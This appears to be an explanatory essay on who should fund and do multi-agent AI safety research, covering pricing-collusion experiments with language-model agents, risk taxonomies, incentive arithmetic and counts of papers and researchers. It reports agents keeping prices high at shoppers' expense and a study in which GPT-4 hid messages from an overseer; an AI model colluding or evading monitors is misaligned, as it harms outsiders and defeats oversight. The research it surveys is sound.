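# Who should do multi-agent AI safety research, and does it draw researchers from single-model alignment?

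## What multi-agent AI safety research is, and who could do it

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise when several AI systems interact. For example, programs that set prices for rival sellers can together keep those prices high, and trading programs can start a crash by reacting to one another. A related field, single-model alignment, studies how to make one AI system act as its developer or user intends. In both fields, an "agent" is an AI system that plans a step, takes it, observes the result and continues, without anyone directing each step.

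A pricing experiment illustrates the difference. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products and had a large language model set the price for each. In every round, each agent received both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own seller's sales and profits, and instructions to put that seller's long-run profit first. The instructions did not mention cooperating with the rival, and the agents could not exchange messages. The researchers did 42 runs of 300 rounds with GPT-4, half with each of two wordings of the instructions. Prices settled above the competitive level under both wordings. Under the wording that only repeated the importance of profit, the two sellers together earned close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. The August 2026 revision of the paper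 extends the result to GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

The market's demand formula lets a reader work out the temptation each agent faced. Each unit costs the seller 1 to supply, and a seller $i$ who charges $p_i$ sells, per round,

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The competitive benchmark is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price. Here both prices are about 1.47, and each seller earns about 22. If both charge 1.92, they earn about 34 each. But if one cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41 in that round and the other about 20, so a seller considering only that round should cut. The agents kept their prices high anyway, apparently in part because of the prospect of retaliation. When Fish and colleagues overwrote an agent's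 notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and reran the market from that point, the agent set substantially higher prices.

Neither agent disobeyed anyone. The researchers had picked GPT-4 because it did best in a trial with only one seller, so it would have passed a test of the model alone. The shoppers lose out, and neither agent works for them.

Better alignment might help, since a developer could train these agents not to keep prices up at shoppers' expense. But it is hard to specify what to train for, because a high price isn't misconduct by itself, and whether it is part of a collusive pattern depends on what the other seller does. It also depends on details unrelated to the model's character. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that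 set one price per round after reading the raw record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that occasionally revised a range of possible prices, using summaries of their own profits, drifted towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues concluded that auditors need to examine how a firm deploys a pricing agent as well as its model and prompt.

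*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes this point formally. In its model, each agent has its own memory and tools and can send numbers to the others, and a system counts as unsafe if any agent ever requests a tool from a forbidden set. Some pairs of agents in this model are safe on every input when alone but unsafe together. The result shows only that such pairs exist, and experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary agents combine this badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when evaluators have already judged each agent safe.

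### One principal or several

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that belong to different owners, defines a system as single-principal if every agent answers to the same principal, perhaps through a coordinating agent. A system is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. A firm that splits a programming job among twenty agents runs a single-principal system, while the two sellers above form a multi-principal one.

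The number of principals matters more than the number of agents. In the programming firm, someone has the authority to settle any conflict, the agents can more or less assume one another's good faith, and the logs are in one place. No one has that authority over both sellers. Each seller's agent may have reason to misreport, and an investigator would need records from both firms to establish who did what.

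*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body, makes a finer distinction based on who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and a rulebook, as in a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The available controls become harder for any one deployer to apply at each step from singular governance to open environments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, most systems in use today are still teams of agents run by one actor, and multi-principal systems are only beginning to appear.

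The line is not always sharp. Two self-driving cars on one road have different owners, but both owners want to avoid a crash so much that the cars effectively share a goal. The developer of the underlying model can also influence agents that belong to different principals. In the Fish experiment, both sellers used OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI was neither an agent nor a principal, but it could have changed the behaviour of both agents at once, which neither seller could do.

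### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the standard catalogue of multi-agent harms. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and for that reason excludes alignment. It sorts the remaining risks by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

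Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to achieve it together. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The experiment is small and the researchers built the clash into it, but it shows that two competent drivers can still block a road. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to fade as agents get better at communicating.

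Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Overfishing is the textbook example. In a test by Piatti and colleagues, whose results Hammond and colleagues report, groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. More capable models would not necessarily solve this, because an agent that serves its owner more skilfully may also be better at taking more than its share. Aligning each agent with its own owner therefore does not resolve the conflict between owners.

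Collusion is cooperation at others' expense. The pricing agents are one example, and there is also evidence from outside the laboratory. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues cite. This evidence is indirect, because higher margins don't prove collusion.

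Collusion is also a problem for single-model alignment. Several proposals for controlling a powerful model use a second model to monitor it, and they fail if the two cooperate. In another study from the catalogue, Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 could get a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Researchers who work on collusion are arguably in both fields, which will make it harder to tell who has left one for the other.

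Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind the three kinds of failure. Agents may hold private information and have a reason to hide it (information asymmetries). An error can spread through a network, or many copies of one model can make the same error at once (network effects). Competition can favour agents with undesirable dispositions (selection pressures). Systems that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 (destabilising dynamics). Agents may be unable to make promises that others can rely on (commitment and trust). A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has (emergent agency). Multi-agent systems also give attackers new ways in (multi-agent security).

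The experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) include a case of copies of an agent making the same mistake. Agents sharing a job queue of limited capacity began polling it about 30 times a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The paper does not estimate how likely such problems are, and Hammond and colleagues say that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote.

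### Where the field came from

Computer scientists have studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, but the concern with safety is much more recent. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classed situations by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems, and observed that research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one human and one system. They found this understandable, since that case is simpler to think about and still unsolved. But they argued that a situation with one human and one system wouldn't last long, a claim they called the multiplicity thesis. In their view, once somebody can reliably direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, its makers may disagree about how to use it, and they will have money to gain from selling copies while competitors build their own.

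Critch and Krueger considered arguments for and against doing technical research on multi-agent safety in advance. An optimist can point to the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and conclude that people will sort out coordination once they have safe individual systems. A pessimist can point to the flash crash. Critch and Krueger didn't claim to know which view is right, but made a value judgement that it is wise to prepare. Much of the disagreement about how to divide researchers between multi-agent safety and single-model alignment still depends on that judgement.

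Later the same year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) set out a more hopeful programme of building AI that helps people and machines find arrangements that leave them jointly better off. The researchers worked at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo, and they wanted the new field to draw on economics, political science, law and psychology as well as computer science. They named the skills cooperation needs (understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions) and warned that the same skills could help agents exclude or coerce.

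The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021, with an initial $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation listed Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among its prospective trustees.

### The candidates

Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable models, and they can study their own agents in large numbers before anyone else has them. But Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announces a joint funding call, acknowledges that no single laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone.

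University groups bring theory that predates language models. Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists add mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to produce a desired outcome. Computer scientists in multi-agent reinforcement learning train several agents by reward in a shared environment, so each agent's learning changes the problem for the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first major grant, $500,000, to one such group, Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on game theory for advanced AI agents.

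Nonprofits do some research themselves, and they also fund research and train people. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, runs summer schools and doctoral fellowships. Government AI institutes study the risks of AI and can commission work that no company has asked for, as Australia's institute did with Reid and colleagues.

In practice these groups overlap a good deal. The Hammond catalogue has 44 authors from 30 institutions. Eighteen of the institutions are universities, and the others include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no government AI institute. Economists and computer scientists at Harvard and Penn State ran the Fish experiment, with support from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

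### Two questions, and the evidence for each

Funders of this field have to decide which of these institutions should do the work, and whether paying for it will take people from single-model alignment. The second answer depends partly on the first. Suppose a funder pays for ten researchers in multi-agent safety. If four of them would otherwise have worked on single-model alignment, alignment loses four people, a displacement share of 40%. If all ten would otherwise have designed auctions, alignment loses nobody. A grant to an economics department and a new team inside a frontier laboratory could therefore draw very different numbers of researchers from alignment, even if they produced the same papers.

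Nobody can observe what a researcher would have done without the grant, so the evidence on displacement must be indirect. Counts of papers and people set an upper limit, since multi-agent safety can't have taken more researchers from alignment than it has in total. Studies of other sciences, such as biology and physics, have measured whether grants move scientists between topics, but we can only guess whether their results apply to AI safety. Career data can help show what happens after someone leaves alignment. If there are more qualified applicants than posts, someone else can fill the gap. If experienced supervisors are scarce, alignment could lose several researchers when one supervisor leaves.

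The theory of incentives can help decide who should do the work by distinguishing harms that companies have a commercial reason to prevent from those they don't, but it can't show how large either group is. Published research is a better guide to what each kind of institution can do with its access and training, though an incomplete one because laboratories choose what to publish. Funders' rules and surveys of experts record the judgement of well-informed people, some of whom stand to receive the money.

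## What incentives and comparative advantage predict

Companies have a commercial reason to fund safety research that also protects their sales or keeps them out of trouble. A funder who supports the same research may be paying for work that would have happened anyway. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify where companies have such reasons by sorting the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into research areas and asking what a company would gain from working on each. Companies don't publish all their research, so a list of publications alone could understate what they are doing.

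### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues looked for three ways a company could gain from safety research. A company known for safe systems should attract customers and staff more easily, and it avoids the damage of a publicised accident. Research can also help a company comply with current and expected regulation. Finally, some safety research makes the product more useful. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. It stops chatbots from insulting customers or producing illegal content too, so a company gains from it in all three ways.

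Concern for reputation gives companies less reason to work on multi-agent safety than on single-model alignment. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, it was clear whose chatbot it was. If two companies' agents together cause a harm that neither would have caused alone, each company can blame the other, or truthfully say that its own agent did nothing unusual, and the public may not know whom to blame. Regulators have the same difficulty, because an effective rule usually has to make someone responsible for following it, and a company that doesn't expect such a rule has no reason to prepare for one.

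Companies do have a commercial incentive to work on multi-agent safety, because customers will pay for agents that work well with other agents. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to matter more to companies as companies built systems that act on their own, but thought the problem of unclear blame might remain. They listed multi-agent safety among the areas that could progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

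The usefulness argument is much stronger for some multi-agent harms than for others. A customer whose twenty programming agents keep overwriting one another's work will complain or switch supplier, so a developer has good reason to fix miscoordination. But customers may profit from collusion, and a real seller in the position of those in the Fish experiment would have no reason to ask the model's developer to correct it.

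Studying how two companies' agents behave together may also require the companies to cooperate, which raises practical problems. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint test of pricing agents, for example, could resemble a forbidden agreement. A company may also have to reveal trade secrets, such as its prompts or training methods, to explain why its agent acted as it did. Delaney and colleagues add the ordinary difficulty of coordinating researchers across organisations. They didn't consider these problems insurmountable. The law often allows competitors to cooperate when the public benefits, as in setting technical standards, and several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for cooperation on safety.

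These predictions are judgements, not measurements, and they leave out what the people in charge care about. Delaney and colleagues excluded companies' values because it is hard to tell how values affect the choice of research topics, and because profit may count for more as the stakes grow. The exclusion matters for at least one topic, "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. Delaney and colleagues judged that companies had little commercial reason to do this work, yet Anthropic's researchers had pioneered it, and they thought Anthropic might well continue. They also noted that senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, although none of the 80 company papers they collected was mainly about multi-agent safety. Weak incentives make research on a topic less likely, but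 a few motivated people inside a company can still do it.

### How much of the harm a developer pays for

A small model shows how much difference unclear blame can make. Its numbers are hypothetical and come from no published study.

Suppose that agents meet in pairs at random, that every meeting carries the same expected harm, and that one developer supplies a share $s$ of all agents. There are three kinds of meeting:

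| Who supplied the two agents | Share of all meetings | When $s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplied both | $s^2$ | 0.09 |
| The developer supplied one | $2s(1-s)$ | 0.42 |
| Other companies supplied both | $(1-s)^2$ | 0.49 |

Say the developer bears the whole cost of harm between its own agents and half the cost in mixed meetings, through lawsuits, lost customers or bad publicity. Its share of all harm is then

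$$s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2s(1-s) = s$$

If nobody can establish whose agent was at fault in a meeting between two companies' agents, and neither company pays, the share of all harm that the developer pays for falls to $s^2$.

Suppose a research project costs 1 and would prevent harm of 5, spread evenly over all meetings. With $s = 0.3$ and blame in mixed meetings split in half, the project saves the developer $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$, so it is worth funding. If nobody can assign blame in mixed meetings, it saves the developer only $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$, and the developer should turn it down, even though society would still gain 5.

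Even when blame is perfectly clear, a developer with 30% of the agents will fund only projects that prevent more than about 3.3 times their cost in harm, because it recovers just 30% of the benefit. When it can't be blamed for meetings between its agents and other developers' agents, the multiple rises to about 11. In both situations, it would reject a project that costs 1 and prevents harm of 2, even though the project would be a good use of society's money.

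The result changes if the project concerns only swarms, meaning teams of agents that run on one developer's models. Preventing harm of 5 could then save the developer the full 5, because every agent in the swarm is its own. Laboratories therefore have good reason to study the swarms they run themselves, and much less reason to study how their agents behave when they meet a rival's. That roughly matches the line between single-principal and multi-principal systems, except that two customers can use the same model, as the sellers did in the Fish experiment, so agents with different principals can still belong to one developer.

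The model assumes that developers bear the whole cost of harm among their own agents, which probably overstates their share. If the victims are shoppers who never bought anything from the developer, it may lose no customers, and it would bear a cost only if a court or regulator imposed one or newspapers made a scandal of the harm. For collusion, then, a developer's true share of the cost could be close to zero even when it supplied every agent involved.

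### What could change the calculation

Lawmakers could change it most directly. Under a rule that charged every developer the full harm whenever one of its agents took part, a developer with 30% of the agents would face $0.09 + 0.42 = 0.51$ of all harm, and the project above would save it 2.55. To enforce this rule, a court would need records of which agents were there, but no single organisation has those records when agents meet over open infrastructure. Liability can also discourage research. Delaney and colleagues point out, in discussing model organisms, that a company that demonstrably knew of a danger may be easier to convict of negligence. A company that had carefully documented its agents colluding with a competitor's would be in the same position.

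Customers may give developers a reason to study rivals' agents in some mixed encounters. A business that sends an agent to negotiate with suppliers will want one that nobody can cheat, and it might choose a developer on that basis. But developers would then study rivals' agents only to serve their own customers. If every developer responds by training a harder bargainer, the agents may reach fewer agreements, and customers as a group may be worse off. Customer demand also doesn't protect outsiders.

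A dominant supplier would have stronger reasons to act. At a share of 0.8, the developer's portion of the harm is 0.64 even when nobody can assign blame in meetings between its agents and other developers' agents, and the project saves it 3.2. The project breaks even at a share of about 0.45, so a company that supplied nearly half of all agents would fund this research alone, without any change in the law. A dominant supplier would be an odd thing to hope for, though, because copies of one model can make the same mistakes and, as Bichler and colleagues found, sometimes keep prices high when they compete with one another.

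Developers could also share the cost. Suppose three companies supply 30%, 30% and 40% of agents and nobody can assign blame in mixed meetings. The project saves them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.8, so none of them will pay for it alone, but their combined saving of 1.7 is more than it costs. Antitrust worries and trade secrets do the most damage here, because they hinder a deal that all three companies would want. Even if the companies share the cost, though, nobody pays for harm in mixed meetings, so they would still pass over projects that prevent harm of less than about 2.9 times what the projects cost.

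Some funders already reason this way. In their 2026 funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners predict that market forces will address some multi-agent problems but not others. Reviewers have to consider whether "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes a commercial solution unlikely. By the arithmetic above, a proposal about encounters between rival companies' agents should pass that test more easily than a proposal about one company's programming team.

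### Who gives up the least

Laboratory researchers could do multi-agent work even when their company has little commercial incentive to support it, because a funder or a motivated executive could pay them to do it. Whether this is a good use of their time depends on what they would stop doing.

Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a task should go to whoever gives up the least other valuable work by doing it, even if somebody else is better at the task. In another hypothetical example, a researcher at a frontier laboratory is better at both single-model and multi-agent work than a game theorist at a university. In a year, the laboratory researcher can produce 4 units of useful single-model work or 2 units of multi-agent work, while the game theorist can produce 0.5 units of single-model work or 1.5 of multi-agent work.

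For each unit of multi-agent work, the laboratory researcher gives up 2 units of single-model work and the theorist gives up a third of a unit. If the theorist does the multi-agent work and the laboratory researcher does the single-model work, together they produce 4 units of single-model work and 1.5 of multi-agent work. If they swap, they produce 0.5 units of single-model work and 2 of multi-agent work. The swap adds half a unit of multi-agent work and loses 3.5 units of single-model work, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of multi-agent work is worth more than seven units of single-model work.

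Suppose a funder wants 2 units of multi-agent work rather than 1.5. The theorist should still work on it all year, and the laboratory researcher should add three months, which reduces single-model output from 4 units to 3. The example therefore implies that laboratory researchers should take up multi-agent safety after the theorists are fully occupied, or for parts of the work that theorists can't do.

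Those parts may be large. Suppose the theorist can't make progress without experiments that only the laboratory researcher can run, and that these take three months. The pair then produce 3 units of single-model work and 1.5 of multi-agent work. The theorist should still take the lead, because the laboratory researcher would need nine months to do the 1.5 units alone, and the pair would then produce only 1.5 units of single-model work, even if the theorist switched to it. But single-model alignment still loses some work, although the grant went to a university. If the experiments took more than about seven and a half months, it would be better for the laboratory researcher to do the multi-agent work alone.

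Model access can also reverse the result. Access is what a researcher may do with a model, such as query it, read its internal states, retrain it or see records of its use. A theorist who can't get at realistic agents might produce 0.2 units of relevant multi-agent work in a year instead of 1.5. The theorist would then give up 2.5 units of single-model work for each unit of multi-agent work, more than the laboratory researcher gives up, so the laboratory researcher would have the comparative advantage in multi-agent safety. The advantage switches when the theorist's yearly multi-agent output falls below 0.25 units. A funder might then do better to negotiate access for the theorist than to hire anyone. Delaney and colleagues reason similarly about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. They think universities might suit it well because researchers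 can make progress without the largest models and can publish what they find.

The example also assumes the theorist might otherwise work on alignment. Many game theorists never would, so for them the loss to single-model alignment is zero rather than half a unit. The example leaves out the time and effort needed to move between fields, which could be high for a theorist who has never trained a model.

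### What Critch and Christiano disagreed about

Comparative advantage can help assign multi-agent work to people, but a funder still has to decide how much of that work to support. That depends partly on how much single-model alignment work companies would do on their own. Critch (2020) took an unusually strong position on this in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, challenged him in the comments.

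Critch scored ten research areas on how helpful more work in each would be to "existential safety", by which he meant preventing extinction-scale risks to humanity from AI. He called the scores entirely subjective. He gave 1 out of 10 to research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, writing that "myopic commercial incentives" favor it so strongly that it is unlikely ever to be neglected. He also gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches a system what people want. Advertisers had always needed it, he argued, and he expected it not to be neglected at all by 2030.

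He also claimed that contributions to AI alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety". His stated reason was about timing, not whether industry will solve alignment. He argued that progress in alignment would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about them. Someone could accept that companies will work hard on making systems reliable and still reject this argument.

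Critch also did not recommend multi-agent research in general. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10, because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, and he expected it to stop being neglected by 2030. He made an exception for research that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, though he worried that machines might learn to cooperate in ways that exclude people. He gave his highest scores to interpretability and to accountability, which concerns holding people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, came next.

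Critch expected companies to neglect harm to outsiders from interactions between systems. In his discussion of side effects, he argued that it is easier to punish an outcome legally when there is a responsible party. Companies could therefore make their products legally acceptable by addressing accidents and the harm each system does on its own, without addressing the harm from interactions. Delaney and colleagues reached much the same conclusion four years later by considering reputation and regulation.

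Christiano first objected to the assumption that a company releases a system as soon as it reaches some fixed level of reliability, which would mean that better reliability research only brings the release date forward. He thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and without the research it would release one with 5 for each. If research raises reliability to 6, the company can release at a speed of 4, and the public gets a more reliable system. Critch later replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data, and the answer may well differ between a medical device and a chatbot.

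He also thought Critch had overlooked the plain argument for alignment. AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and this would happen less often if developers had better control over what their systems try to do. Critch had listed two uses for alignment, as a metaphor for governing AI globally and as a way to build powerful systems that make the world safer. He had compared the second to taking over the world. Christiano answered that aligned systems could do much more modest things, such as helping people negotiate and draft agreements.

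Christiano's remaining objection bears most on who should do multi-agent research. Once a developer can align a system with one person, he argued, it can also align a system with a company or a government, and the systems can take part in existing markets and democracies. He agreed that many serious problems would remain and asked which of them technical research could solve. He thought improving institutions was one of the most valuable things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier. He said the systems themselves would need to be transparent and visibly fair, or they would add to political conflict.

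Christiano didn't claim that alignment would make multi-agent research unnecessary. When another commenter asked why anyone should put all their hopes on aligning single systems, he said he wasn't taking a strong stand for that. He wanted to understand why Critch thought the alternative was so much more important even before considering how few people worked on it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent one, and said it was that low mainly because companies already had strong incentives to avoid it. He may therefore have agreed with Critch about incentives, but he was much more optimistic that existing forms of governance would handle the rest.

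Another commenter, Nisan, doubted the premise about companies. Companies could release products with slipshod alignment that passed internal review and provoked no immediate lawsuits but were still dangerous. Nisan thought the free market might not align a system with one person or with many people, so both would need special effort. The incentive analysis of Delaney and colleagues gives this some support, because it considers different kinds of alignment research separately. They expected companies to concentrate on ways of using human feedback that already work and bring quick returns, and to put less effort into speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Research on stopping systems from seeking power could make products less valuable, since customers want agents that pursue goals persistently.

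So how much alignment research loses when someone leaves depends on what they were working on. If they leave a team that makes a chatbot more helpful, the company has a strong reason to hire a replacement. If they leave a small group working on debate, there may be no commercial reason to replace them.

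## Counts of papers and researchers

The prediction that companies would neglect multi-agent safety rested partly on a count of their papers. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about how models behave on unusual inputs, and 9 about tests for dangerous capabilities. The remaining 11 covered other subjects. None were about multi-agent safety, and the only other subject without a paper was "control", which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if its developer has failed to align it.

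The zero for multi-agent safety says something about the companies, but also something about the search.

### Where the zero came from

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers they found by reading the companies' websites by hand. They also counted papers on a preprint server if the first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation and the title contained one of the safety terms that a program searched for. They then assigned each paper to the single category that fitted it best.

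The count could miss multi-agent work at every step. DeepMind's original paper on Melting Pot, a set of test environments that measure whether agents cooperate in groups, came out in 2021, before the period began. The update came out during the period, but its title, "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. The first-author rule excluded papers that company researchers had worked on but not led. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the Hammond catalogue of multi-agent risks, which appeared too late for this count. Even if it had appeared in time, it would have counted for neither company unless one of them had put it on its website, because Hammond worked at neither.

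Because each paper went into only one category, the multi-agent count left out some work on interactions between AI systems. One example is OpenAI's paper on "prover–verifier games", in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Delaney and colleagues reasonably filed it under human feedback, since its purpose is to make one model's answers easier to trust. They put debate in the same category. Collusion between two models would undermine either method, so some of the 31 human-feedback papers probably bear on multi-agent safety too.

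Delaney and colleagues admitted most of this. They wrote that the zero understated what companies were doing, and mentioned DeepMind's "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, whose work was probably relevant although the team didn't describe it as safety research.

Outside critics found gaps in other categories. Stein-Perlman (2024), in a LessWrong post titled *IAPS* after the institute that published the study, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reported that the study had missed about half of the company's output on mechanistic interpretability. He linked three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would count under a looser definition. Delaney replied that most of the papers had neither the right words in their titles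 nor a link on the company's website. He declined to add them by hand because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. Conmy thought DeepMind's blog posts were of comparable standard to Anthropic's informal interpretability updates, which Delaney had included because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

A rough calculation shows how much these gaps affect the count of zero. Suppose the companies had published five multi-agent safety papers and the search had an even chance of finding each. It would have missed all five only about 3% of the time. But people who work on cooperation between agents often don't use the vocabulary of safety, so the chance of finding each paper may have been only one in five, and the search would then have missed all five about a third of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that the companies published nothing on multi-agent safety,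 but good evidence that they published far less on it than on human feedback.

### Adding the universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted far more papers over a longer period. They started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Meta, Microsoft and the three in the earlier count) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

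Universities published about twice as many safety papers as companies, but they also published more papers overall. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'.

Across all their generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Some of this lead surely reflects the attention that makers of famous products get. The data also omit OpenAI's well-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total for all its other papers in the data was only about 17,700.

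Strauss and colleagues agreed with the earlier count that companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Their main complaint was that companies publish little about what happens after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

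None of the eight areas covers interactions between AI systems. The search terms for commercial uses include advertising and hiring but not pricing or collusion. Strauss and colleagues mentioned "distributed and cooperating AI systems" as a growing source of danger but reported no count of research on them.

The Fish experiment on pricing agents would not have entered Strauss and colleagues' sample. Its title contains "large language models", so it would have passed their initial search, but its authors' universities are not among the six. If a Stanford economist had written it, it might have been one of the 795, but the published totals would not identify it as multi-agent work. Research that trains agents in simulated games would usually have failed the initial search, which required a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". Their count therefore neither confirms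 nor contradicts the zero. It is more useful on the general question of who does safety research, since a funder who looked only at laboratories would miss about two-thirds of the safety papers from these eleven institutions.

### How many people

Paper counts are a poor guide to how many people work on a subject, because one person can write six papers in a year and one paper can have 44 authors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual guide to research agendas, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on each of most agendas. The 2025 edition covers work that appeared between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one FTE.

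Six agendas come under the heading *Multi-agent first*.

| Agenda | What its researchers study | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to existing human practices and institutions | 5 | 8 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving an AI's values from models of civic deliberation | 5–10 | 8 |
| Aligned to who? | Handling the variety of human values and cultures | 5–15 | 9 |
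| Aligning what? | Treating markets, cultures, institutions or the drives within one AI as things to align | 5–10 | 13 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Using game theory to predict how AI agents will behave together | 10 | 12 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Testing and auditing groups of AI agents | 10–15 | 12 |
| Sum | | 40–65 | 62 |

The sum is too high an estimate of the size of multi-agent safety, because most of the agendas are about which people's values an AI should serve, or about what alignment means, and a researcher could pursue them in a world with only one AI system. Only the agendas on theory and tools are directly about several AIs, and together they have 20–25 FTEs. The boundary is a little blurred, since the list for "Aligning what?" includes a paper Hammond co-wrote on how groups come to cooperate.

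Even 20–25 is probably too high, because the same people appear more than once. Critch, Hammond, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld are named under both theory and tools. The three people (Richard Ngo, Emmett Shear and Jan Kulveit) and three organisations named on the review's page for *Aligning what?* also all appear on its page for *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*. Arb Research says that people and papers can belong to several agendas, but it doesn't say whether it divided each person's time between them. If it didn't, and the same small group accounts for most of both estimates, the true figure for theory and tools could be as low as 10–15.

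Arb Research estimated that 100–200 FTEs work on reverse engineering, a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which is four to ten times the figure for theory and tools. It estimated that more than 500, "in some sense", work on adjusting models' behaviour through repeated rounds of training, which is what most laboratories' post-training teams do.

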